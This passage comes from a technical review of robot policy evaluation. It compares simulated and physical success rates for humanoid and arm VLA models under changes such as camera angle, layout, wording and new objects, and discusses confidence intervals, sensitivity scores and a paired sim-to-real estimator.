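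The 95% interval for the 70% success rate runs from 48% to 85%. Since the environment and the object were always new together, the result doesn't show which of the two caused the failures. It also lacks a clear baseline. Elsewhere in the study, the same method succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts at this task, under conditions that Nai and colleagues don't specify. If those attempts used familiar environments and objects, the drop would be 15 points, plus or minus about 25. The experiment shows that a humanoid can often do this task in places it hasn't seen, which no simulated test can establish, but it provides little evidence of how much the new places reduced the success rate.

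In *FORGE*, Xing, Fan and colleagues (2026) varied the physics instead, by changing the load in a box that a G1 squatted to lift and then carried. The robot made 20 attempts with each of four loads. It succeeded in all 20 with an empty box and with 0.5 kilograms, and in 18 of 20 with 1 and with 2 kilograms. The 95% intervals for the success rate are 83.9–100% for each of the two lighter loads and 69.9–97.2% for each of the two heavier ones, so a small drop in success and no drop are both plausible.

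All four conditions were baseline tests for the policy, because its training included 80 demonstrations at each weight. The heavier boxes may have been partly new to the tracker, because its training added at most 0.3 kilograms to the hands, though it also exposed them to contact forces. Training another policy on boxes of up to 1 kilogram and testing it at 2 kilograms would provide a perturbed test with the same equipment. Xing and colleagues also pushed the wrist with a force of 30 newtons and dragged the body by 50 centimetres, but they show representative recordings of the recovery without counting successes.

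HUMANO's 2,500 simulated episodes can reveal small losses that twenty trials per condition would miss. But extra episodes reduce only the error from chance. GR00T N1.7's simulated success rate of 72.5% comes from 80 episodes and has a margin of error of about 10 points. Running 8,000 episodes would shrink that margin to 1 point, but the physical robot would still succeed about 45% of the time.

### Does a simulated loss predict a real one?

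Accurate predictions of success under a changed condition don't guarantee accurate predictions of the drop in success from the baseline. In the invented example below, three policies have the same baselines in simulation and on the physical robot, and the changed condition is a turned camera.

| Policy | Baseline, both worlds (%) | Turned camera, simulation (%) | Turned camera, robot (%) | Loss, simulation | Loss, robot |
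|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 65 | 75 | 15 | 5 |
| B | 50 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| C | 20 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

With the turned camera, the simulated and real success rates have a linear correlation of 1, because A is much better than C both in simulation and on the robot. The simulated and real losses have a correlation of −1. A looks the most sensitive to the camera in simulation but is the least sensitive on the robot. A study therefore has to compare the losses themselves.

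*REALM* (2025) comes close to such a comparison. The researchers ran nearly 800 pairs of simulated and physical attempts on a robot arm, with three VLA models, seven tasks and five kinds of change, and scored how far each attempt got through its task. Simulated and physical scores correlated closely overall and under individual changes, and they were also close to equal. This is stronger evidence than correlation alone, because if the scores match both at baseline and under each change, the drop caused by each change must also be similar. However, there were fewer than eight pairs for each combination of policy, task and change, so only averages across combinations are reliable.

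*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) asks directly whether the same changes do the most harm in both worlds. Its team tested five VLA models on nine tabletop tasks with a physical arm and in three simulators. They changed the appearance of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction, or the object to handle. Each combination of policy, task and change had 20 simulated and 5 physical attempts. For each policy, they calculated the sensitivity to change $d$ as

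$$I_d = \frac{S_{\max} - S_d}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}},$$

where $S_d$ is the success rate under that change, and $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the policy's highest and lowest rates across the changes. The least harmful change scores 0 and the most harmful scores 1. The table gives averages over the five policies.

| Change | Physical arm | REALM | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
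| Wording | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 | 0.34 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| New object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 | – |

Only REALM ranked the four changes in the same order as the physical tests. VLA-Arena made new layouts look far more harmful than new objects, so a developer who relied on it would have collected the wrong demonstrations. REALM's ranking of the policies also matched the physical tests most closely, with an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. For any single kind of change, a random ordering of the five policies would reach 0.70 or higher about 12% of the time. SIMPLER's weak result shows that a simulator's validity may not carry over to a new set-up, but it doesn't refute the 2024 study, which used other policies and robots.

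The sensitivity score doesn't measure how much a change lowers the success rate. If four changes gave success rates of 80, 79, 78 and 76% in simulation and 80, 60, 40 and 0% on the robot, the two sets of scores would be identical. The formula also omits the unperturbed baseline, so even the change that scores 0 may have lowered the success rate substantially.

Brief fine-tuning on REALM's simulated data made the simulated results match the physical ones more closely. The average rank correlation for the policies rose from 0.70 to 0.88, and the average error in the sensitivity scores fell from 0.11 to 0.04. Without fine-tuning, policies probably fail in simulation partly because the simulated images and contacts are unfamiliar. According to the study, too much fine-tuning makes policies repeat fixed motions, which hides how well they generalise.

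None of these papers makes this comparison on a humanoid, where a turned camera or a new layout can also upset the robot's balance. The arm results are a poor substitute. Changes in appearance, including blur, did the least harm on the physical arm, but blur did the most harm in HUMANO's simulated tests. HUMANO's blur may have been stronger, and only a test of the same blur on a physical humanoid would show whether it does as much harm there as in simulation.

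Several of HUMANO's shifts would be easy to reproduce on a robot. Software can blur the real camera's images by the same number of pixels, and a tester can turn the camera by 15 degrees, reword the instruction or start the robot 10 centimetres further back. New lighting is harder to match because a brightness setting in a simulator doesn't correspond directly to a lamp.

The largest simulated losses take the fewest physical trials to check. In HumanoidArena, π0.5 with SONIC dropped 58 points when the door was retextured. To check this drop on a robot, a team could train the same policy on real demonstrations with one door, then test it before and after covering the door with printed film. If the physical loss is similar, about 15 attempts with each surface would be enough to detect it. Confirming that a 5-point loss in simulation is also 5 points on the robot would take well over a thousand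 attempts.

For smaller losses, a tester can combine the two kinds of trial. Run a large number of simulated episodes, then repeat $n$ of them on the robot from matching starts. With $\bar S$ for the average simulated result, and $R_i$ and $S_i$ for the physical and simulated results of pair $i$, the estimate of physical success is

$$\hat J_{\text{real}} = \bar S + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i - S_i).$$

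The second term corrects the simulator's average error, however large it is. If simulated and physical results vary equally, this estimate is more precise than the $n$ physical trials alone only when the correlation between paired episodes exceeds 0.5. This requirement is stricter than a correlation between policies, because the simulator must predict which starting conditions will lead to failure. LocoManiLab's simulated and physical scenes match only approximately, so its results can't show whether a humanoid simulator meets this requirement.
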